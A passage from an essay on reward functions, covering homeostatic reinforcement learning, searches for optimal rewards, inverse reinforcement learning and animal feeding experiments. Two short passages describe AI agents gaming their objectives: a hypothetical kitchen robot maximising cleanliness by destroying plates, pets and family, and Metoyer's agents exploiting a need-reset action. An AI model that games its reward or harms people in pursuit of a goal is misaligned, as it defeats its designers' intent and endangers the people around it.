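The thirst penalty helps because the agent's life is short. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a good enough learning method could find the fittest policy with fitness alone as its reward. The penalty lets a shorter-lived agent learn early on that thirst is bad.

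Short lives can also favour something like play. In another simulation, closed boxes contained food only during the second half of an agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a smaller penalty for being hungry next to a box that was just opening (−0.01) than for being hungry otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward practised opening boxes for the first 10,000 steps without getting any food, and were ready when the food appeared.

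Limited memory has a larger effect. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other corridors. The agent couldn't see the worm from a distance and didn't remember where it had already looked. With a reward only for eating, it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found some before. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function that they found produced about 409:

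$$R = 0.147 \times [\text{just ate}] + 0.989 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from this term, but an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating. This makes the agent search the corridors systematically. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this agent with one that kept track of where it had looked. Over a longer run, the forgetful agent with the best reward ate about 65% as many worms as the agent with a memory.

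Sorg and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, this time letting it see the worm. When the worm was farther away than that, an agent rewarded only for eating moved at random, because it predicted the same reward for every move. A reward for actions it hadn't taken recently made it search better, and in some cases helped as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward did better than the one for eating.

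The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reach a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants. Anyone else would leave more by wanting food and sex as well.

These simulations show that selection can favour rewards for things other than fitness, but not which rewards natural selection favoured, because a search can only find rewards that are among its candidates. The thirst penalty, for example, could emerge only because Singh and colleagues let reward depend on thirst.

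Rewards of this kind also do more than speed up learning. A designer who only wants faster learning can add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. These bonuses cancel over a long life, so they don't change which policy is best. If Φ is minus the drive, the bonus is D(H) − γD(H′), where H′ is the next internal state. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is D(H) − D(H′), which is this bonus minus (1 − γ)D(H′). This extra penalty at every step makes low drive a goal in its own right, so an animal with this reward will keep its drive low even when this reduces its fitness.

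### When selection would favour a homeostatic reward

Suppose for a moment that fitness depends only on staying alive, and define the drive in a given state as minus the logarithm of the probability of surviving a day in that state. The probability of surviving T days is then

$$e^{-D_1} \times e^{-D_2} \times \dots \times e^{-D_T} = e^{-(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_T)}$$

The animal most likely to survive is therefore the one with the lowest total drive. For example, if drive is 0.01 times the square of the food deficit, two days at a deficit of 2 give a total drive of 0.08 and a 92% chance of survival. One day at 0 and one at 4 give 0.16 and 85%. Homeostatic reward with γ close to 1 would push an animal towards the steadier diet.

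This version of the drive also has natural units, since a degree of fever and a shortage of salt are both measured by how likely they are to kill. But as with surprise, thirst makes food less valuable only if the dangers of thirst and hunger interact.

A homeostatic reward therefore suits needs that saturate, such as hunger, since a well-fed animal gains little from more food. The reward has a set point in the ordinary sense only if too much is dangerous as well as too little, as with salt or temperature. It is most useful when the animal has several needs, because an agent rewarded for meeting only one may neglect the others, as happened in the thirst simulation.

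Reproduction doesn't fit homeostasis as well. If each mating adds about as many offspring as the last, selection doesn't favour a set point for matings, although it may favour a rest between them. When parents care for their young, selection can favour rewards for acting against the parent's own bodily needs. For example, a parent might expect to raise two more offspring if it survives. Giving up a meal for its pup might raise the parent's risk of death by 5 percentage points and the pup's chance of survival by 20. The parent would then lose 0.1 expected offspring and gain 0.2, so selection would favour giving up the meal even though the parent's drive increases.

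Resources that an animal can store are somewhere in between. Juechems and Summerfield note that bodies store energy and bank accounts store income, and the owner can later exchange one asset for another. Extra savings may be worth less and less, but they rarely become harmful. A reward that keeps growing, but at a decreasing rate, would fit this better than one that turns negative above a target.

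Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for good rewards among those with a homeostatic form. His agents lived in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, and had "needs" to see new views, pick things up, put things down, and open or close things. The search set how much each need mattered, how much an action relieved it and how fast it grew back. In the reward that one search method selected, only the need for new views grew back. The other needs gave reward only once per episode, which makes sense if the task is to fetch one key and open one door. But half of the possible settings for each need had no regrowth, so chance alone would give at least three such needs about 31% of the time. The search also could not test whether selection would produce a homeostatic form, because every candidate already had one.

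The selected reward helped agents on a task that the search had not used. Metoyer then retrained agents with an extra action that reset all their needs to zero without penalty. On one task, their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had not included this action, so it had not selected against rewards that agents could exploit by using it. Saccharin may attract hungry rats for a similar reason, if sweet things without calories were rare where their ancestors lived.

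### Is reward enough?

The designer of an artificial agent can skip the search and write the reward directly. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, knowledge, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things go, predict messes from conversation and persuade children to make less mess in order to maximise its reward.

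Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the plates, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person has to add constraints and revise them whenever the household changes, so some of the intelligence comes from outside the robot. He also argues that real rewards have several dimensions that often conflict, and that something outside the agent usually has to decide how to trade them off.

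The example of the destructive robot is a good argument against choosing a reward carelessly, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a robot would still need perception, memory and planning to get rid of a family. Glukhov's point about where the reward comes from is stronger. The hypothesis is about what could follow from a suitable reward, and it leaves open what makes a reward suitable and who supplies it. Juechems and Summerfield make the same complaint about reinforcement learning as a theory of animals. The optimal-reward framework partly answers these questions and is compatible with the hypothesis, and Satinder Singh helped to develop both.

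Glukhov also uses economic examples to argue that people don't always seem to maximise income. A typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals would earn more from legal work. A defender of the idea that people maximise reward could say that innovators also find their work fulfilling. Glukhov answers that once we add enough rewards of this kind, we can no longer tell what anyone is maximising. Explaining charity by saying that people predict they will be charitable has the same problem.

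### What a single number can express

Whether one number can represent a goal is partly a mathematical question. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, summarise a theorem that Bowling and colleagues published in 2023. It concerns an agent's preferences between possible futures, including gambles over futures. A reward that depends only on what happens at each step can represent these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

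- Completeness: given any two futures, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out infinitely bad outcomes.
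- Temporal γ-indifference: if the same step comes before two futures, the difference in value between them shrinks by a factor of γ and doesn't otherwise change.

A homeostatic agent can seem to break the last condition. A thirsty rat prefers a future with water to one without, but putting a long drink before both futures reverses its preference. This happens only because the description omits the rat's internal state. Once we include it, drinking at a deficit of 3 and drinking at a deficit of 0 are different events, with rewards of 5 and −1 under the squared drive from earlier.

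With the internal state included, the agent meets all five conditions. Each step has one reward, D(H) − D(H′), so each future has one return. Returns are numbers, so any two can be compared, and preferences based on them can't form a cycle. The value of a coin toss between two futures is the average of their returns, which gives independence, and continuity holds as long as the returns are finite. The return from a step followed by a future is the step's reward plus γ times the future's return, which gives the last condition. An agent that regulates its body this way is therefore still maximising reward, and homeostasis is a claim about what that reward is.

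Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed drive function reduces several needs to one number. They object that bodily variables have lethal limits, so a need may act as a constraint to satisfy, with no further benefit from doing better. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 5%. A safe field offers 1 unit of food with no risk, and a dangerous one offers 10 units with a risk of 8%. The dangerous field exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers the safe one. But suppose each option becomes a coin toss between that field and staying at home, where there is no food and no risk. The toss with the dangerous field now offers an average of 5 units at a risk of 4%, which is within the limit, while the toss with the safe field offers half a unit. The animal's preference therefore reverses, which violates independence. Its best policy is to choose at random,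 visiting the dangerous field 62.5% of the time, whereas an agent maximising a single reward never needs to choose at random.

This shows that some goals can't be expressed as a single reward, but it is less clear that animals have such goals. Selection would usually favour accepting a 5.1% risk if the extra food led to enough extra offspring, so a steep penalty near the lethal limit seems more likely than an absolute risk budget.

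Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because nothing ranks grass against grasshoppers. But completeness applies to the preferences of a single agent, and no agent has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. They also cite a proof by Miura that multidimensional rewards can express more than a single number can, and evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features. The brain may well keep several signals separate, but an animal that can go to either food or water still has to weigh them against each other somehow.

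Maximum occupancy departs further from ordinary reward than homeostasis does. If an agent has two buttons that do nothing, always pressing the left one and always pressing the right one are equally good, so the independence axiom requires any mixture of the two to be just as good. An occupancy-maximising agent prefers the mixture. Its reward is still a number, −ln π(a | s), but that number depends on the agent's policy as well as on what happens.

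### Objectives that agents generate

So far, the reward has come from evolution or from a designer. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an intelligent agent can choose its own. In his main example, the agent picks a goal g and receives a reward of 1 when it gets there. To choose between goals, it uses the prediction errors that it expects along the way. When we add these up with discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in the homeostatic return, and leave

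$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

V is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. Suppose the agent already knows how to reach a door, where V and V̂ are both 0.9. It can also learn to reach a shelf, where V is 0.6 and V̂ is 0.1. U is 0 for the door and 0.5 for the shelf, so the agent chooses the shelf. Once it has mastered the shelf, U falls to 0 there too, and the agent looks for another goal. U is also 0 for an impossible goal if the agent knows it is impossible.

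One difficulty is that the agent must learn which kinds of goals tend to turn out better than it expects. If it knew V, it would correct its estimate.

Gershman's theory fits evidence that people's momentary happiness in a gambling task depends on recent prediction errors. If people's estimates are too optimistic, so that news would lower them, the theory can also explain why some people, such as those at risk of Huntington's disease who decline a genetic test, avoid information. It can explain why pigeons give up food to get information early, provided that their estimates are too pessimistic. Both explanations are plausible, but an experimenter would have to measure the optimism or pessimism separately to test them.

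Gershman acknowledges that we can rewrite any agent of this kind as an ordinary reward maximiser by including its internal condition and current goal in the state. He thinks the advantage of choosing goals is practical, because an agent that has settled on one can ignore much of the world while it plans. But it may stick with a bad goal for too long, as people often do.

*Habitats* (2026) applies a similar idea to a population. It describes a system that keeps many reward functions, each paired with a policy trained on it, and creates new ones by modifying those that survive. A pair survives only if its policy does better on its own reward than both the other policies and random behaviour. No designer specifies an overall fitness function, but the survival rule still determines what kinds of reward can persist.

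An agent that chooses its own goals also needs something to make it look after its body. In Gershman's main example, every goal has a reward of 1, so being well hydrated is rewarded no more than standing in a particular corner. If the agent already knows the way to the water, U is 0 there however thirsty it is. He adds a weight on V so that agents still pursue goals they have mastered, but this doesn't favour water over the corner. He suggests that selection removes the worst choices, since an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not live long. Selection would presumably also remove animals that didn't care about thirst, unless they had another reward that depended on their bodily state.

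## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the objective

A hungry rat walks to its food whether it is reducing a drive, avoiding surprise or keeping its options open. Watching it for longer, or in more situations, can rule out some explanations. But behaviour alone would not reveal the objective even to an observer who knew exactly what the animal would do in every state.

### Inferring reward from choices

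Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed three ways to do this. They hoped it might show, among other things, what reward a natural system such as an animal is optimising.

They also described the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only in some conditions, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travellers' choices, points out. If an animal's actions affect how long it lives, the extra 10 per step rewards it for living longer.

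*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Ng and Russell settled on a single reward by choosing the one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by a clear margin. The convention is reasonable, but we have no particular reason to think that an animal's actual reward produces such a margin.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. Chance is one source of ambiguity. Suppose a lever delivers food on half of a rat's presses, and ignore any later effects of the food. A reward of 4 for food and 0 for an empty tray averages 2 per press, but so does a reward of 0 for food and 4 for an empty tray. To find out which the rat likes, we would have to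 change the lever, for instance so that it always delivers food.

An agent's mistakes can reveal how much more it values one option than another. If it chooses options with probabilities proportional to e^(value), and takes the better of two options 88% of the time, their values differ by about 2. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, although the ambiguity about chance remains.

But we can interpret the mistakes in more than one way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that a model from machine learning and a model from economics are equivalent. In the machine-learning model, the agent gets a bonus for the entropy of its choices. In the economic model, the agent gets no such bonus, but its liking for each option varies randomly in ways the observer can't see. If this variation follows a certain distribution, each action has the same probability in both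 models.

The maximum occupancy principle with β = 0 is the machine-learning model whose only reward is the bonus. So an agent that wants only variety behaves exactly like one that acts on random whims. The second agent also avoids dead ends, because its favourite of four options is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on average, while a single option is worth 0.

An observer who leaves a variable out of the state may attribute its effects to the reward. With the squared drive, a unit of food is worth 5 at a deficit of 3 and −1 at the set point. An observer who can't measure hunger might conclude that food is worth 2, the average, or that the rat's tastes keep changing. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rewards which change over time add ambiguity at every step, and drifting set points would presumably do the same. Behaviour also depends on beliefs, since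 a rat that refuses an unfamiliar food may dislike it or may expect it to be poisonous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to an agent's model of the world for this reason.

The results so far assume that the agent is competent, or that we know what kind of mistakes it makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. If we know nothing about the planner, any reward is consistent with any policy. A rat that walks to its food might like food and plan well, or hate food and always choose what it expects to be worst. It might also have a reward of 1 for exactly the actions it takes.

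Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one, because the perverse explanations are about as simple and some are simpler. Watching the agent in more environments may not help either. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that come from something other than its behaviour. This problem seems less serious for rats than for people, because biologists can study how a rat learns by recording from its brain, but those recordings are evidence beyond behaviour.

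### Rewarding relief or penalising discomfort

Homeostasis is also ambiguous, because two different reward schemes make the same behaviour optimal. An animal might get a reward whenever its drive falls, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, or it might get only penalties, at each step and in proportion to its drive.

This is because homeostatic reward, as noted earlier, equals a shaping bonus (the bracket below) minus a penalty:

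$$D(s) - D(s') = \big[D(s) - \gamma D(s')\big] - (1-\gamma)\,D(s')$$

Ng and others proved in 1999 that such a bonus never changes the best policy. Here the discounted bonuses add up to the starting drive, which the agent can't change, so only the penalty affects which policy is best. Yoshida and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with linking homeostatic reward to shaping.

Here are the two paths from the earlier discussion of discounting, with γ = 0.9.

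| Path | Drive at each step | Return from relief | Return from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Detour | 4, 5, 2, 0 | 3.32 | −0.68 |

The direct path is better by 0.48 either way. If the animals choose between whole paths with the usual kind of noise, both take the direct one about 62% of the time.

An experimenter could tell the two animals apart by changing how patient they are. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for agents with the entropy bonus, observing behaviour under the same reward but two discount factors can resolve the ambiguity. If γ rises to 0.99 and the penalty stays at 0.1 per unit of drive, the direct path's advantage falls to 0.05 for the animal rewarded for relief, which then takes that path only 51% of the time. For the penalised animal the advantage is still about 0.5. It would be difficult, though, to make an animal more patient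 without changing anything else about it.

The animals also differ if death ends all rewards and penalties. With γ = 0.9, a rat stuck at a drive of 9 loses nothing by dying if its reward is relief. If it receives penalties instead, it loses 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9. Dying at the next step would limit the loss to 0.9, so the rat would do better by dying. Selection would presumably remove a reward that favours death in this way.

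Asking an agent to compare experiences would reveal more about its objective than watching its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a judge whose choices were noisy in the usual way compared short fragments of experience, including an empty one, enough comparisons would determine the reward of every possible event. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing hunger would judge an hour of steady hunger no worse than the empty fragment, but an agent penalised for being hungry would judge it worse. A rat can't make this comparison, because its choices always have later consequences.

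### Set points that fit anything

All of this assumes that we know the drive. If a theorist can invent the drive after seeing the behaviour, homeostasis can explain any behaviour. Suppose a rat turns round three times and lies down. We could say that it had a need to turn round, with a deficit of 3 that each turn reduced by 1. We could invent a similar need for any sequence of actions, much as we could explain any action by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the animal is about to do.

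Moving a set point is a less obvious way to protect the theory. To explain why animals overeat tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the homeostatic reward for each portion. They show that, with the squared drive and K units of nourishment per portion, this bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), or to the animal underestimating its fullness by the same amount.

For example, suppose T is 4 and K is 1. A rat that starts at its set point gets rewards of 3, 1 and −1 for three successive portions, so it stops after two. A rat with no bonus and a set point 2 units higher would get the same rewards.

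An experimenter could distinguish the bonus from a moved set point by halving the nourishment in each portion and keeping the taste the same. A rat with the bonus should then stop 4 units above its original set point, whereas a rat whose set point had moved would still stop 2 units above it. A rat that always underestimated its fullness by 2 units would also stop there, and distinguishing it from the rat with the moved set point would probably require a measurement inside the animal.

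### Settling points

An example shows how to describe a settling point as if it were a set point, as Keramati and Gutkin suggest. Suppose a rat gains 10 units of fat a day from its food, whatever its weight, and burns a tenth of its fat. If h is its fat, the daily change is 10 − 0.1h, so it settles at 100 units. Now define

$$E(h) = 0.05\,(h-100)^2$$

The slope of E is 0.1(h − 100), which is the negative of the daily change, so the rat's fat always moves downhill towards the minimum at 100. E has the same form as a squared drive, but nothing in the rat stores the number 100 or computes E. With several variables, the body might spiral towards its settling point instead of going straight downhill, but some function still decreases the whole way.

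In their reply to the *eLife* reviewers, Keramati and Gutkin call the choice between set points and settling points a matter of viewpoint. This is true if E is only an as-if description. But if the drive is meant to be the signal that trains the rat, the two accounts predict different results.

A rat starved down to 80 units would return to 100 on either account, so its recovery wouldn't show which is right. Measuring how hard it works for food at 80 would be more useful. A rat with a drive should work harder than usual, while the rat in the example would go on eating the same amount. The experimenter could also make the food richer, so that the usual meals add 12 units a day. The rat in the example would settle at 120, but a rat that regulates its fat around 100 would eat less.

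### Tests that separate the theories

Keramati and Gutkin listed predictions in response to the charge that their theory could not be falsified. One concerns meals larger than the animal's deficit. Suppose a rat has a deficit of 2 and must eat the whole of any meal it chooses. The table compares the squared drive with a version that ignores excess, and with the older idea that reward is need times amount (scaled here to match the squared drive for very small meals).

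| Units in the meal | Squared drive | Squared drive, ignoring excess | Need × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | −5 | 4 | 20 |

The rat should avoid a meal of 5 units if its drive is symmetric, but prefer it to all the others if reward is need times amount. Small meals hardly distinguish the theories. For the test to work, the rat would also need enough experience to know how filling each meal is, and no reason to expect a shortage later.

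Keramati and Gutkin's prediction that an animal will prefer to have a good event before a bad one is a weaker test, because any agent that discounts future rewards will have this preference, including one with fixed rewards of 1 and −1. The strength of the preference is more informative. At a deficit of 2, gaining a unit and then losing it gives 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, and losing a unit and then regaining it gives −5 + 4.5 = −0.5, so the gap between the two orders is 0.8. At a deficit of 4 the gap is 1.6, while with fixed rewards it is 0.2 at any deficit.

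The models also make different predictions about what happens when the dose shrinks. In a simulation, each lever press delivers 1 gram during the first hour and 0.125 grams during the second. After the change, Keramati and Gutkin's agent waits as long as usual before pressing, because it expects the usual dose. The smaller dose leaves most of its deficit, so it presses several more times in quick succession before settling into a faster steady rate. Older models, in which the animal simply responds whenever it falls below its set point, predict the faster rate without the burst.

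A burst could also have other causes. Keramati and Gutkin dropped a similar argument about animals that suddenly get nothing, after a reviewer objected that an animal will keep pressing for a while just because pressing used to work. An experimenter could check by pumping the missing 0.875 grams into the animal's stomach after each press. If this reached the animal's internal sensors quickly enough, a burst caused by need should disappear, while one caused by old expectations should remain.

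Changing an animal's need tests whether it recalculates rewards. Suppose a rat with plenty of salt learns that a lever delivers salty water, which raises its drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. The experimenter then makes the rat 3 units short of salt and disconnects the lever, so that pressing can't teach it anything new. A rat that remembers the outcome and calculates the reward from its present state expects its drive to fall from 9 to 4, a reward of 5, and should press at once. According to Keramati and Gutkin, incentive salience theory instead multiplies the stored value of −1 by a positive factor for need, which can never make it positive. Their own account of habits has the same limitation, so a rat that failed this test might still have a homeostatic reward.

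Keramati and Gutkin's theory also separates the amount an animal senses, which determines the reward, from the amount that reaches its tissues, which determines when it has had enough. Suppose an animal is 2 units short of water and gets one unit per press, half by mouth and half directly into its stomach. It senses only half a unit, so a press is worth 2² − 1.5² = 1.75, compared with 2² − 1² = 3 if it drank the whole unit. It should therefore press more slowly but take the same total. If taste alone were rewarding, the animal would have no reason to stop at that total.

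But the sensed amount could become another adjustable number. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin by saying that animals overestimate its nourishment, and the weak appeal of intravenous food by saying that animals sense no nourishment from it. One test would be whether animals lose interest in saccharin after long experience of its effects.

The next table summarises the predictions for agents that discount the future, know what each outcome does and can plan. "Same" means the same prediction as homeostatic reward. The table omits fitness because selection could favour any of these rewards.

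| Objective | Meal larger than the need | Good event before bad | Smaller dose | New need, no new experience | Water into the stomach | Every need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | Worth less, then harmful | Preferred, more strongly when need is greater | Burst until the deficit is gone | Can turn from bad to good at once | Little reward, but ends thirst | Rest |
| Need × amount | Worth more | Same | Same | Stronger or weaker, but not bad to good | Same | Same |
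| Active inference | Same | Same | Same | Same | Depends on which sensations it prefers | Same, once nothing is left to learn |
| Learning progress | No effect | No preference | Brief rise while it learns the new dose | No change | Rewarding only while new | Explore, then rest |
| Empowerment or occupancy | Worth no more once energy is ample | Matters if energy is nearly gone | Burst only if energy is nearly gone | Changes if the need limits future options | Useful if it prevents death | Stay where options are greatest, or roam |
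| Fixed reward per unit | Worth more | Preferred, equally at any need | No burst | No change | Depends on what earns the reward | Keep eating |

Active inference makes nearly all the same predictions here as homeostatic reward, provided that its preferences have the same shape as the drive. The test with two water spouts distinguishes them better, because only active inference gives a mildly thirsty rat a reason to gather information it can never use.

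Keramati and Gutkin also predict that a rat can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. They interpret the theory of allostasis as treating such anticipation as a reflex. If the rat did learn to press the lever, that would count against the reflex account. It would not show that the rat's reward is homeostatic, because a rat with a fixed dislike of cold could learn the same behaviour.

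### What recordings and interventions add

Choices show only what an animal has learned from its rewards. A recording can also show when a reward signal occurs and how large it is, even if the animal has no choice to make. For example, an experimenter could give an animal meals of different sizes and see whether the signal rises and then falls as the meals get larger.

Bodily need could affect such a signal by several routes. Keramati and Gutkin describe neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to deprivation and excite dopamine neurons by releasing the chemical orexin. The hormone ghrelin, which reflects hunger, also excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. But a reviewer pointed out that a brain can signal metabolic state without regulating it around a set point. The reviewer also asked why background dopamine stays high during a meal, when each bite should matter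 less than the last. Keramati and Gutkin replied that their model covers only brief bursts of dopamine.

Even a perfect recording of reward prediction errors couldn't show whether an animal is rewarded for relief or penalised for discomfort. Suppose a rat expects to stay at a drive of 4 forever, but unexpected water brings it to 0, where it stays. If relief is rewarding, the rat expected no reward and gets 4, so its prediction error is 4. Now suppose discomfort is penalised by 0.1 per unit of drive at each step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The rat valued its old state at −4 and values its new one at 0, so its prediction error is again 4, even though it gets no reward for the water. The two errors match in general because the difference in learned values exactly cancels the difference in reward.

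An experimenter could tell the two rats apart by blocking the reward signal at the moment of drinking and leaving the learned values alone. The rat rewarded for relief would then have a prediction error of 0 and learn nothing. The penalised rat would still have an error of 4, because it wasn't getting any reward at that moment anyway. Blocking the dopamine burst would probably stop both rats from learning, so the experimenter would have to find and block the reward signal before the dopamine neurons combine it with the rat's expectations.

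## Evidence from hunger, thirst and salt appetite

A thirsty animal tastes water as soon as it drinks, but its blood recovers only later. Either event could reward it, or the animal could simply like the taste. Experimenters have tried to separate these possibilities, for instance by putting food or water straight into an animal's stomach or offering it something sweet without calories.

### Delivery to the mouth and to the stomach

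In a classic 1952 experiment, Neal Miller and Marion Kessen found that hungry rats learned to go to a place where milk was injected into their stomachs, but learned faster when they could drink it. Berridge counts the difference against drive reduction, but Miller and Kessen thought their results supported it. In related experiments, 14 cc of milk delivered to the stomach by tube reduced rats' hunger compared with the same volume of salt water, and drinking that much milk reduced it more. Drive reduction therefore also predicts that drinking will be the stronger reward. On either interpretation, milk in the stomach was somewhat rewarding.

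Experiments on whether rats will press a bar for food delivered to the stomach have produced conflicting results, and Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, describes a likely reason. In 1962 Epstein and Teitelbaum seemed to show that rats would feed themselves this way. Garvin Holman could not replicate their result at first, and then noticed that they had used a refrigerated diet and a tube that ran through the nose and throat, so each press cooled the rat's throat. Holman's own rats pressed for cold food through such a tube, but were much less likely to press when the food was warm or the tube bypassed the throat. The few that still pressed licked and gnawed the bar as if they were eating it. When Holman used a retractable bar, which gave the rats little chance to lick it, they did not press for food.

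In a 1976 experiment, rats that had learned to press for food they could eat pressed vigorously in the first session in which food went straight to the stomach. They gave up over the next nine sessions, much like rats that got water or nothing. Rats that got morphine in the stomach kept pressing throughout, so an infusion into the stomach can sustain pressing.

Keramati and Gutkin rely on a similar experiment on thirst, which David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty doves first learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which gave one group water by mouth and sent the same amount straight to the stomachs of the other group. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecking it more and more before slowing down, but the second group never switched. McFarland also delivered water by both routes at once, in different proportions.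 The birds stopped after the same total amount, however much of it came by mouth. Water in the stomach therefore ended their thirst without rewarding them for pecking.

It isn't obvious why milk in the stomach rewarded Miller and Kessen's rats when water in the stomach didn't reward doves. The review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* suggests that stomach delivery reinforces actions only when the volume is large, partly because each small portion takes effect too slowly for the animal to connect it with the preceding action.

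### Sugar without sweetness

Slow effects can still change an animal's preference for a flavour. In Holman's last experiment, hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then received eggnog in the stomach. On alternate days they drank a different flavour and received water. When Holman later offered both flavours without infusions, the rats took about 65% of their drink from the one previously paired with eggnog, but this preference disappeared after 20 minutes. Later experimenters got much larger effects. According to *Learning of food preferences*, nutrient infusions can turn an inborn dislike of a bitter or sour taste into a strong and lasting preference.

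Holman's solution contained saccharin, so sweetness might still have mattered. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) used mice that can't detect sweet tastes because they lack the gene *Trpm5*. These mice still came to prefer sucrose solution, and drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum, as eating something tasty normally does. As a control, the experimenters used sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Scientific American reports that normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the mice without *Trpm5* didn't.

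*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a similar experiment, in which mice received sucrose on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups of sweet-blind mice later favoured the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time. Sweet-blind mice that also lacked a group of hypothalamic neurons favoured it 50% of the time, which is chance, though only one of the two comparisons with the control groups was significant at the 5% level. The same researchers had earlier found that mice preferred sucralose to sucrose only if their dopamine neurons were artificially stimulated when they tasted the sucralose.

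These results suggest that calories are rewarding in themselves, but experiments with other sugars point to something more specific. Sclafani describes what happened when he and his colleagues paired flavours with different infusions into the stomachs of hungry mice:

| Infusion | Provides energy | Binds to the gut's glucose transporter | Mice learn to prefer the paired flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
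| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A form of glucose that the body can't use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No | No |

The reward depended on the transporter, not the energy. The review *Dietary sugars* reports the same pattern in sweet-blind mice, which learn to prefer glucose but not fructose. The intestine seems to have separate sensors for fats.

Hungry mice will lick a dry spout to have fat pumped into their stomachs. When the experimenters raised the fat concentration from 7.5% to 15% or 30%, the mice adjusted their licking and got roughly the same number of calories per hour. Holman would probably have objected that licking a spout stimulates the mouth. In 2016 Sclafani noted that nobody had yet tried these infusions with a retractable bar.

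One result is harder to fit in. *Acute High Fat Diet Consumption Activates the Mesolimbic Circuit* reports that eating high-fat food activated cells in the reward regions of mouse brains, but putting the same food straight into the stomach did not. In the area that contains the dopamine neurons, the experimenters counted about 40 active cells in one group and 51 in the other, which is not a reliable difference. But these mice weren't hungry, and a count of active cells after one feeding could easily miss a brief or gradual release of dopamine.

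### The homeostatic reply

Keramati and Gutkin's explanation, as we saw, is that reward depends on the effect an animal expects from the taste. In their formula, this estimate replaces the real effect:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + \hat{K})$$

Here K̂ is the estimated change in the body and K is the actual change. For a dove that gets water through a tube, K̂ is 0 but K is not, so the dove stops being thirsty without learning to peck. Using an estimate also lets the reward arrive within seconds, as the dopamine response to food does. But maximising reward keeps the body stable only if the estimate is right on average.

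Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, add a rule for correcting the estimate. After each taste, K̂ moves a fraction ε of the way towards K. Suppose a hungry rat is 3 units short of food and initially estimates that a mouthful of saccharin is worth 1 unit. With the squared drive used earlier, its reward is 9 − 4 = 5. If ε is 0.1, after ten mouthfuls the estimate falls to 0.35 and the reward to about 2. After 50 mouthfuls the reward is close to 0.

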